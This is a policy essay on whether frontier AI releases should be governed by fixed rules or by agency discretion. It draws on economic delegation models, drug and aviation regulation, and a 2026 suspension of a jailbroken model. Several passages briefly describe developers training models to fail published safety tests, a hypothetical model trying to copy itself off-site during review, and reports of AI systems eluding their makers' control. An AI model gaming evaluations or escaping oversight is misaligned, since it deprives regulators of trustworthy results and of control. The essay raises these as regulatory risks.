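The weakest part of the case is probably the $12 million estimate for writing the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, says there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. It predicts that developing the missing methods and training the assessors will take several years. If so, the estimate may be far too low, and good tests for some risks could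 not be ready this year at any cost.

An advocate of rules can answer that judgement requires the same science. If nobody knows how to measure whether a model might escape human control, an official who must decide whether that risk is "unreasonable" has to find out while a developer waits. Discretion therefore doesn't avoid the measurement problem. The drafter of a rule still has the harder task, because the official needs to understand only one finished model, while the drafter needs a method that will work on models nobody has built yet.

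### Commitment and the decision to invest in safeguards

Kaplow's cost comparison assumes that officials will follow a rule once they have written it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott studied governments that can change their minds. They showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule, because people decide what to do now partly by predicting what the government will do later.

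"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, so the government announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is its best option. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented the problem.

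A finished AI model is in some ways like the houses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would bring $2 billion in benefits and $1.5 billion in expected harm. Safeguards costing $100 million would reduce the harm to $200 million, but only if the developer adopted them before training. The agency announces that it will refuse any model without them, but the developer skips them anyway. The model's benefits still exceed its harms by $500 million, so if the agency's job is to weigh benefits against risks, it should approve. The developer can foresee that and save its $100 million. If the agency had no choice but to refuse, the developer would have paid for the safeguards, and the net gain would have been $1.7 billion.

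The developer also needs to believe that the agency will approve a model that does have the safeguards. Kydland and Prescott saw the same problem with patents. Once an invention exists, a government could benefit the public by cancelling the patent, and inventors who expect this will invent less. A developer may likewise fear that officials will ask for more after it has paid for the safeguards, or refuse the model for an unrelated reason.

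These two doubts can be put into one condition. Let *V* be the value to the developer of releasing on time, *C* the cost of the safeguards, *p* the chance of approval with them and *q* the chance without them. If the developer cares only about approval, it will invest when

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

If approval is worth $500 million to a developer and safeguards cost $100 million, the developer gains from adding them only if they raise the chance of approval by more than 20 percentage points. Under a rule that officials reliably follow, the chance might be 95 per cent with safeguards and 5 per cent without, which makes the safeguards worth $450 million. If officials sometimes overlook missing safeguards and sometimes refuse well-protected models, the chances might be 75 and 60 per cent. The safeguards are then worth only $75 million, so the developer skips them. It would also skip them if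 the agency refused nearly every model, because with chances of 15 and 5 per cent they would be worth only $50 million. A developer will therefore invest in safeguards only if they make a large difference to the decision, which strictness alone does not ensure.

Anthropic's experience could reasonably lower other developers' estimate of *p*, since the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before restricting the model.

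The argument is weaker for safeguards that a developer can add quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier while Fable 5 was offline, and officials lifted the controls after 18 days. An agency can credibly threaten to hold a model back until the developer adds such a safeguard, even without a rule. Committing to a rule in advance matters more for precautions that a developer has to take early, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or protecting the weights from theft during training.

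Reputation can also partly substitute for a rule. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983, in a model of monetary policy, that a government may keep its promises without a binding rule if breaking them would make people distrust it later. Frontier developers are few and deal with the same agencies repeatedly, so reputation could have this effect in release reviews. This is less likely when the officials change with each administration or the White House can overrule them.

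A rule solves the problem only if officials can't easily drop it. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that people would notice a departure, and procedures that made changes slow except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress pass economic policy rules that took effect two years later. Several generations of AI models can appear in two years, so that delay would keep a mistaken pass mark in force for too long. The 180 days in the FRONTIER Act's July text is a more plausible compromise. Drafters would also need to define an emergency narrowly, since officials could otherwise describe almost any new model as one.

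### Published hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short, unsigned American proposal, would apply fixed criteria to safeguards. It objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Nuclear facilities, by contrast, fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Without a similar system for AI, the proposal argues, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain about who is liable.

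NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with an implementation plan. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to models and facilities, and check the safeguards during development. They would deal with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

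This would answer much of Bailey's complaint. A developer could look up the safeguards for its model's level, and an official who demanded more would have to explain why. It would also help with commitment, since examiners could find a missing safeguard before the developer had a finished model to defend. But the proposal does not say that examiners could block a release, so it is unclear what would happen if a company refused to fix a fault they found.

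The proposal's analogies also make the task look easier than it is. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much of each radioactive material they hold, which is a measurable quantity. Biosafety levels, the other analogy, are simplest to apply to familiar pathogens, and laboratories have to assess the risk of unfamiliar ones. A new frontier model is more like an unfamiliar pathogen. The proposal covers the risks for which the Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed evaluation methods, and it allows six months for work that the institute expects to take years. Agencies could probably publish something by the deadline, but some levels might have to begin as standards described in words, such as "could materially help a novice", with numbers added later.

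Other recent demands leave the choice between rules and discretion more open. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law", and for governments to set safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell also wants mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

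In these documents "standard" has its everyday meaning of a requirement, which could be a numerical limit or a ban on "unreasonable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation was objecting to companies' discretion, and Congress could meet that objection by giving an agency wide discretion. The group went further in the coalition letter it led with the Center for Democracy and Technology about the unpublished White House framework. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes the letter's claim that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews. Publishing those parameters would at least show outsiders how much the government had left to judgement.

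The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation. It puts the need to define harms and acceptable risks first, ahead of the power to stop a model. That order is sensible if officials are to use the power consistently.

### Building to the test

The usual objection to a published test is that developers will learn to pass it without making their models safer. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a box-ticking attitude, and some companies have gone further and cheated. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution properly only while the test was running.

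A developer that knew the questions could easily cheat on the virology test with a limit of 60 per cent. It could train the model to answer those questions wrongly or refuse them. The model might then score 40 per cent without being any safer, and an official bound by the score would still have to approve it.

Advocates of rules can reply that the agency needs to publish the pass mark and what the test covers, but not the questions. Medical licensing exams work roughly like this. Candidates know the syllabus and the pass mark and can practise on sample questions, but they don't see the real ones beforehand. A developer could also use published samples to estimate its model's score fairly well. The agency could replace the questions on a fixed schedule and promise to use the version in force when a developer submits its model for the whole review. In the illustrative year above, replacing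 the questions once, for $2 million, would raise the rule's cost to $18.8 million, still well below the standard's $29.8 million.

Secret questions give some discretion back to the people who write them. If next year's questions are harder, models will score lower, and a limit of 60 per cent will let through models that would have failed this year. The agency can guard against this by running the old and new versions on the same set of existing models and adjusting the limit so that the same models pass both. It can also publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders can check whether the test was fair. Neither precaution requires keeping the whole framework secret, as the White House has done.

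These measures help against memorised answers, but not when the test measures the wrong thing. If the danger is that a model can patiently coach someone through laboratory work, and the test asks only about textbook virology, a developer can reduce the model's textbook knowledge, pass a new and secret test without cheating, and release a model that is nearly as dangerous as before. If the test does track the danger closely, the government should want developers to build their models to pass it.

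## The case for broad agency discretion

Advocates of discretion worry more about dangers nobody thought of in time to write a test than about a badly chosen virology test, which an agency can replace once someone notices the fault. Suppose the law lets an agency refuse a model only if it fails a listed test, and the list covers weapons and hacking. If a model passed every test but tried to copy itself to a server outside the laboratory during the review, the agency would still have to approve it.

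Drug regulators have faced a version of this problem. When Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who refused to approve thalidomide, began her review in 1960, she did not know that the drug caused birth defects, and no regulation required its maker to test for them. She thought the company's safety data were thin, and she later saw reports of nerve damage in adults. The 1938 law required evidence that a drug was safe but didn't list the ways it might be unsafe, so she could keep asking for more. Her refusal kept thalidomide off the American market in the 1960s, though *Certified Safe* still counts 17 abnormal births in the United States. The drug injured thousands of children abroad. Kelsey is famous partly because she turned out to be right, but an official with the same freedom could also keep a useful drug from patients for years.

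AI developers have had surprises too. *Certified Safe* describes abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew, and it counts writing a comprehensive list of requirements among the five main obstacles to its own proposal. When Trump signed Order 14409 in June, its threshold covered only cyber capabilities, although researchers had warned about loss of control for years. By September, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), there had been alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, and he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing".

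A legislature could end its list of dangers with "any other serious danger to the public". That phrase would cover a model that tries to copy itself, but it is a standard, so the agency would have to decide what counts as serious. A legislature that wants protection against unlisted dangers therefore has to grant some discretion. The remaining dispute is over how much to grant and what limits to attach.

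### Sunstein's problems with rules

In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected the main complaints about rules. Rules are often too crude for the variety of cases they cover, and they become outdated as circumstances change. Because it is clear what a rule covers, someone who wants to do harm can also stay just outside it. A developer facing a compute threshold of 10^26 operations could stop slightly below it and improve the model by other means.

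Sunstein also argued that strict rules can lead people to use discretion covertly. A jury that thinks a mandatory sentence is too harsh may acquit a defendant it believes is guilty. Likewise, a reviewer who worries about a model that has passed every test may claim to doubt the results, ask for the tests to be rerun and let the deadline pass. This is probably worse than open discretion, because the developer never learns the real objection and cannot answer it.

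But Sunstein did not want officials to decide everything case by case. He thought a great advantage of rules was that they let people who disagree about much else agree on what the law is. He recommended comparing rules and judgement in each setting, allowing officials to soften rigid rules, and preferring rules that leave outcomes to private choice. Tradable pollution permits are an example of such rules, since the law caps total pollution and firms decide who cuts. This would be harder to arrange for frontier models, where one release could do catastrophic damage. His article supports the criticism of rigid rules better than it supports giving an agency broad discretion.

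### Decisions that nobody can justify in advance

An agency sometimes has to decide before anyone can know the answer. Adrian Vermeule's *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2017) describes a case in which the US interior secretary had to decide whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was threatened. Scientists had discredited the old method of estimating its population by counting droppings, and a newer method was not yet reliable. The secretary found that the lizards were surviving in most of their range, and a court rejected the finding because the evidence did not support it. Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, replies that the evidence did not support the opposite finding either. The law required a decision, but the secretary had no good reason to prefer either answer. Vermeule thinks courts should accept either one in such cases.

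He says the same about how cautious an agency should be. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits at best and do $10 billion in harm at worst, and nobody can put a probability on either (the figures are invented). An agency that gives the worst case a weight of 10 per cent values the release at 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion, or $0.8 billion, and approves it. An agency that gives the worst case a weight of 20 per cent values it at −$0.4 billion and refuses. The weight expresses an attitude to risk, so more careful reasoning will not show which agency is right. Gersen and Vermeule, in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), add that the Supreme Court has consistently overturned judges who tried to make agencies assume the worst.

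A lawsuit Vermeule discusses about a laboratory is closer to AI. The Energy Department wanted to handle dangerous pathogens at Lawrence Livermore, which also does nuclear weapons research. It estimated the harm from a pathogen release with a model built for accidents and natural disasters, and opponents objected that terrorists choose their targets. Terrorists might even react to the department's choice of model, because a government that seems complacent is a more tempting target. The court let the department rely on its own experts. A hacker could similarly study which weaknesses an AI release review checks for and concentrate on the others, so an agency may never be able to settle on one correct estimate of the risk.

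This defence of discretion has two limits. Vermeule is arguing about what courts should do when a statute leaves a choice open, and he accepts that Congress may close it. Congress could, for example, order the agency to refuse any model whose worst case it cannot rule out. (He also took for granted that courts would defer to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, but his main argument is about choices the law already permits.)

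He also expects agencies to gather any information worth gathering before they guess. The June 12 letter would be hard to defend by that standard. Anthropic checked the suspected flaw by giving the same task to eight other models, and the government could have done so too. An official might reasonably have acted first and checked over the weekend, but the information was obtainable, unlike in the lizard case.

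### When an expert agency beats a fixed rule

Political scientists and economists have a simple model of when a legislature should delegate a decision. Let *x* be the level of safeguards that a new AI model needs, where 0 means none and 1 means the strictest available. The legislature doesn't know *x*, but it knows the average, *μ*, and the variance, *σ*², which measures how widely *x* differs between AI models. The loss from a decision is the square of the gap between the level required and *x*, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

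If the legislature writes a rule that requires the same level *d* for every model, its expected loss is

*σ*² + (*d* − *μ*)².

The best it can do is set *d* equal to the average, which leaves a loss of *σ*². An agency that observes *x* can adjust to each model, but it may have a bias, *b*, that makes it always require somewhat more or less than the legislature would want. It chooses *x* + *b*, and its loss is *b*² every time. Discretion is therefore better when

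*σ*² > *b*².

Suppose the level needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average is then 0.5 and the variance is 1/12.

| Who decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Best fixed rule | 0.083 |
| Agency with a bias of 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Agency with a bias of 0.4 | 0.160 |

The agency with the smaller bias halves the loss, and the one with the larger bias nearly doubles it. Discretion and the rule break even at a bias of about 0.29. If the agency is lenient, the losses at the two biases fall to about 0.035 and 0.117 because it can't require less than nothing, but the rule's loss is still between them. Congress seems to behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress delegates more on complicated subjects and less when the other party holds the presidency.

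The result depends above all on the agency observing the risk. If its tests leave uncertainty with variance *v*, its loss rises to *b*² + *v*. Tests that remove half the original uncertainty leave *v* at 0.042, and the agency with a bias of 0.2 then has a loss of 0.082, almost the same as the rule's. If they remove only a quarter, its loss is about 0.10 and the rule is better. An agency that learns nothing has no advantage over the rule, and any bias makes it worse. This makes the model hard to combine with Vermeule's argument, because the model favours discretion on the grounds that the agency knows more than the legislature, while Vermeule's hardest cases are those in which nobody has the relevant knowledge.

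The model also understates how well rules can perform, because it assumes that a rule treats every AI model alike. A real rule can require more safeguards for AI models that score high on a test. The *σ*² in the comparison should then include only the differences that the test misses. If the test captures three-quarters of the variation, *σ*² falls to 0.021, and discretion does better only if the bias is below about 0.14. An advocate of discretion would answer that listed tests capture much less than that when the gravest danger isn't on the list. The disagreement is partly about how much of the variation tests capture, which nobody has measured.

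Squared losses also treat too much caution and too little as equally bad. Suppose instead that being too lenient causes ten times the loss of being too strict by the same amount. The best fixed rule is then much stricter, at 0.76, with an expected loss of 0.19. An agency that is too strict by 0.4 now has a slightly lower loss than the rule, at 0.16, while one that is too lenient by 0.2 has about twice the rule's loss. If the worst AI risks are catastrophic, a legislature should care about the direction of an agency's bias at least as much as its size.

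### "Safe" drugs and "adequate protection"

Congress has relied on open wording for two of the most heavily regulated products in the United States. Drug companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective, but the statute doesn't define "safe". The FDA takes it to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so it can approve a cancer treatment with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", and doesn't define that phrase either.

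Applicants seldom have to work from these phrases alone. In 1962 Congress required evidence of a drug's effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and in 1970 the FDA issued regulations explaining what such a trial involves, including a valid comparison with a control. The agency also publishes guidance on the trials it expects for particular diseases and meets companies before they begin the largest ones. The guidance isn't binding, but a company would need a good reason to ignore it. Companies can also study past approvals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise has design criteria, guides and a review plan. It generally presumes that a plant meeting its regulations provides adequate protection, though it can demand more when it learns of a new hazard.

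These regulators have written many rules under their broadly worded statutes. Their example supports vague wording in the statute more than vague criteria in each decision. The statutory wording is still useful because it lets the agency act on a danger that its regulations don't cover. But the rules took time to develop. The FDA needed eight years to explain "adequate and well-controlled", and AI models change faster than drugs.

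*Certified Safe* proposes speeding this up by borrowing from aircraft certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with each manufacturer on a "certification basis", the set of requirements a design must meet. Most come from existing regulations, but the agency can add special conditions when a design has a novel feature that they don't adequately cover. Each AI model would have a similar list, and the regulator could add a requirement for a danger it first noticed halfway through training. The regulator's approval would also set conditions for deployment.

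The proposal calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, on the grounds that there were only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft without fully understanding the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. Tailoring requirements to a novel design therefore helps only if the regulator understands what is new about it.

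Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple version of drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, many people besides the developer can alter or use it, and the harms are deeply uncertain. They treat this uncertainty as a reason to learn from other kinds of regulation and improve the tests first, whereas Vermeule treats deep uncertainty as a reason for courts not to interfere with an agency.

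### Acting in an emergency

Discretion also lets officials act quickly. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a change to the coverage threshold would have taken effect at least 180 days after publication. But the Commerce Department stopped foreign access to Fable 5 with a single letter. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive and calls a fast and sweeping suspension "the conservative move" if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities. Officials could stop access before settling the technical merits.

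The reasoning is sound when a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse and a mistaken delay is not. The government eventually restored access to Fable 5, but it could not have taken back a working exploit once a foreign user had obtained it. The suspension still harmed customers, all of whom lost the model for 18 days, including those using it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

A rule can be quicker than discretion in an emergency that its drafters foresaw. If the law already required a developer to suspend access whenever a jailbreak produces working attacks that no other public model can produce, officials would not need to spend a day on the phone deciding what to do. Only an unforeseen emergency requires discretion. Settling the merits later also requires a procedure, and the letter of June 12 applied "until further notice" and set no date for a decision. The need for speed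 is a good argument for a power to suspend a model for a few days or weeks, but not for giving officials as much discretion over the next decision.

### What government testers can observe

Every version of the argument except Vermeule's assumes that the agency can recognise a dangerous model. Some American officials probably can. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI is widely credited with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research at OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes CAISI's work as consistently rigorous despite its small budget.

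CAISI can also draw on other organisations. It convenes a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified facilities, according to NIST. The NSA has taken a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark for chemistry risks that the company Scale produced in partnership with the centre. (The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

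CAISI's obvious weakness is its small budget. It had about $15 million in 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. The think tank IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI bought no computing power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Even the larger estimate is about the price of one F-35 fighter, so Congress could fix this part of the problem fairly cheaply.

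Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Developers decide what goes into these documents, so CAISI may have contributed more than they show. But they are among the few public sources of evidence on how much CAISI observes, since it no longer publishes its own reports.

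A larger budget would not ensure that the officials who use discretion are the ones with the expertise. The delegation model assumes that whoever observes the risk also makes the decision. In June, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision by Lutnick and other senior officials. Under Order 14409, the NSA director has both roles, setting the classified threshold and deciding which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards independently.

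The administration has since tried to bring CAISI's experts closer to decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would begin reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News found critics who fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings, and others who expect the move to raise its profile and perhaps its funding. Both groups could be right. In the model's terms, the move might reduce *v*, because decision-makers would hear from the testers directly, but increase *b*. CAISI has also had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted four days.

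## The case for judgement within written limits

A legislature that doubts an agency's expertise or impartiality can still let it judge each model if the law limits that judgement in advance. The law might cap what officials can demand, list the only grounds on which they can act, or make their orders expire on a fixed date. Most of the American bills and plans of 2026 set limits of this kind, though the limits differ widely.

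### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues decide how much to write down by first setting an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. That limit depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely developers' interests match the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. The job should go to whoever has the expertise and the right incentives, can update the text quickly, and answers to someone able to correct mistakes.

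They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie safeguards to capabilities | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Methods are new, and developers know best how to draw out their own models' abilities |
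| Reporting on models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Security agencies know a lot, but attacks on AI are new |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software, looser for AI flaws | Software companies already have good practices to copy |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Drafters can adapt standards from other fields |
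| Research on risks | Abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing misuse | Abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checking training data | Abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks |

The requirements that matter most to a release decision cover capability policies, testing and misuse prevention, and this analysis finds all three abstract. The specific requirements mostly concern reporting. A developer would therefore know exactly which documents to file but have only a general idea of what would get its model approved.

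Schuett and colleagues therefore advise governments to begin with principles, such as reducing risks to "an acceptable level", and to add rules as good practices emerge. Their advice depends on close supervision, perhaps by regulators with permanent desks in developers' offices, and on hiring experts urgently. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed requirements towards principles. But Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators started with less expertise than the developers.

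The advice rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

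Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of these assumptions fails. Some of them look weaker now than they did in 2024.

The biggest change is in what is known about the risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that Anthropic supported only transparency laws in the early years because nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take. He now thinks "the risks are clearly here", and his main evidence is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. He expects risks from biological weapons and loss of control to follow, but is less definite about them. The cyber danger is therefore no longer hypothetical, but a drafter would still struggle to put a number on it because, as the Institute for Security and Technology found, agreed methods for doing so are lacking.

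Safety practices have also settled somewhat. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies on severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's review of legislation up to June 2026, identifies four measures for developers that recur in American and foreign proposals. It adds that only the modest state bills, which mirror what the industry already does, have become law.

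The assumption about uncertainty has held up least well. Schuett and colleagues reasoned that a handful of companies worth billions could cope with some uncertainty about what a principle requires. In June, Anthropic faced a different uncertainty, over whether its best model could stay on sale overnight, and much of the harm fell on its customers.

Together these changes strengthen the case for firmer rules on what developers must test for, publish and report, but do much less to strengthen the case for a numerical pass mark. It still seems easier for officials to judge a finished safeguard than to prescribe one.

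### What a ceiling does to a biased agency

The delegation model shows why even a crude limit can help. The agency that always demands 0.2 more than an AI model needs, on the scale from 0 to 1, has an expected loss of 0.040. Suppose the legislature forbids it to demand more than 0.8.

The ceiling changes nothing for an AI model that needs less than 0.6. For one that needs 0.7, the agency would have demanded 0.9 but can now demand only 0.8, which halves the error. For one that needs 0.95, it would have demanded 1.15, meaning safeguards stricter than any that exist. Its demand is now 0.15 too low instead of 0.2 too high. With the ceiling, the error is never larger than 0.2 and is often much smaller, so the expected loss falls to about 0.029.

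The ceiling works because the legislature knows, before seeing any case, that the agency's highest demands are excessive. When an agency with this bias asks for 0.9, the model needs 0.7, and any demand above 1 is certainly too high. The ceiling blocks the highest demands and leaves the agency free in the rest of the range, where its ability to tell a harmless model from a worrying one is most useful.

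For a bias *b* and a ceiling *c*, the expected loss is

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3.

The first term comes from AI models whose safeguards the agency can set as it likes, and the second from those for which it hits the ceiling. The loss is smallest when *c* = 1 − *b*, so a more biased agency needs a lower ceiling.

| Who decides | Bias of 0.2 | Bias of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule | 0.083 | 0.083 |
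| Agency without a ceiling | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Agency with the best ceiling | 0.029 | 0.075 |

With a ceiling of 0.6, even the agency with a bias of 0.4 does slightly better than the fixed rule. The legislature also doesn't need to set the ceiling precisely. When the bias is 0.2, any ceiling between 0.6 and 1 is better than none.

These figures give equal weight to too much caution and too little. If too little is ten times as bad, a ceiling of 0.8 raises the strict agency's loss from 0.040 to 0.053. The best ceiling is then about 0.94, which hardly constrains the agency. An agency that is too lenient by 0.2 needs a floor, a minimum it must always demand. The best floor is about 0.63, and it cuts that agency's loss from 0.35 to 0.18, just below the fixed rule's 0.19. A legislature therefore has to decide which mistake it fears more before it chooses between a ceiling, such as a restriction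 on the power to block a model, and a floor, such as compulsory minimum safeguards.

### Special conditions for novel aircraft

Aviation has a well-tested way of confining judgement to what is new. The Federal Aviation Administration can add special conditions to its regulations only for a "novel or unusual design feature" (14 CFR § 21.16), and the conditions must achieve a level of safety equivalent to that of the regulations. The agency normally publishes a draft and takes comments. Its officials therefore use judgement about one feature of one design, and must justify it against a standard that every other manufacturer already meets.

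Written conditions can still fail. The agency's 2007 conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries required a design that prevented uncontrolled rises in temperature. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston and another failed during a flight in Japan. The agency grounded the American fleet until Boeing had redesigned the installation. The conditions covered the right danger, but Boeing had underestimated what a failing cell could do, and the agency had accepted Boeing's analysis.

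Special conditions would be harder to use for AI. Aircraft regulators can ask for a level of safety equivalent to existing standards because decades of regulations define those standards, and frontier AI has no such baseline yet. Most of an aircraft's design is also familiar, but if every frontier model has some novel ability that matters to its safety, the special conditions could become longer than the ordinary rules.

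### Severity scales and graded responses

A severity scale limits officials by making their response fit the danger. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor adds up scores for four factors, including how much capability the jailbreak gives attackers, to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the assessor stops scoring and assigns level 0.

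Assessors may also raise the final level above the score, for example if no fix is available soon, but they may never lower it below the score. This guards against a company or agency that wants to play down a problem, but not against officials who overreact, which was Anthropic's complaint in June, and the list of reasons for raising a level is open-ended.

To restrain officials as well, a law would have to set a response for each level. It might, for instance, require a report at level 1, a repair within 30 days at level 2 and limits on the affected feature at level 3, and allow a suspension only at level 4. An official who wanted to withdraw a model over a level 2 jailbreak would then have to dispute the score publicly. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, writes that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure" in a similar argument for his AI Kill Switch Act, under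 which officials would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort.

The draft scale's weak point is its baseline. Anthropic found that eight other models could match what Amazon's jailbreak got Fable 5 to produce, so the jailbreak would probably have scored 0. That score may be correct, but Anthropic both drafted the scale and lost 18 days of sales because of the jailbreak finding.

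Its treatment of Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021, shows the wider difficulty. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw would have been serious then, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. That is sensible for a flaw that everyone has had years to fix. But assessors also compare the model with other public models, so a dangerous ability could drop to 0 simply because several companies had released models that have it.

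### Emergency orders that lapse

Speed is the best argument for discretion, and an expiry date lets officials act fast without keeping the power indefinitely. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, has the most developed version of this approach. The commerce secretary could suspend a model at once on a preliminary view that it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. To issue a final order, which would last 90 days, the secretary would need a written finding with facts and reasons.

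If this text had been law on June 12, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline that afternoon. But he would have had to explain in writing why there was no time to give notice, say what would end the order, describe any repair that could remove the danger, and inform Congress within three days. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing and received a decision within 30 days. It could also have applied to have the order lifted and received an answer within 14 days. The actual letter included none of these explanations or procedures.

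But the protections have a large gap. The secretary, or an officer the secretary picks, would hold the hearing, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The real suspension lasted 18 days, so all of it could have passed without ordinary court review.

Anthropic (2026) suggests a default that is stricter on the government in the policy framework that accompanied Amodei's essay. An agency could impose a temporary remedy in an emergency, but the remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government would therefore have to go to court to keep a model offline, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer has to go to court to get it back online.

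Experience with other emergency powers supports the stricter version, because an expiry date does little to limit a power if the official who wants it can extend it alone. An American president's declaration of national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades.

### Five proposals from 2026

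The proposals before Congress differ in how finished they are. Amodei wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release or reverse it, but only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. The details are in Anthropic's framework, which presents several ways to enforce them as options. In one option, which it calls "cabined discretion", the agency may not act on its own view of the risk. It may act only on four listed violations:

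- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The independent evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
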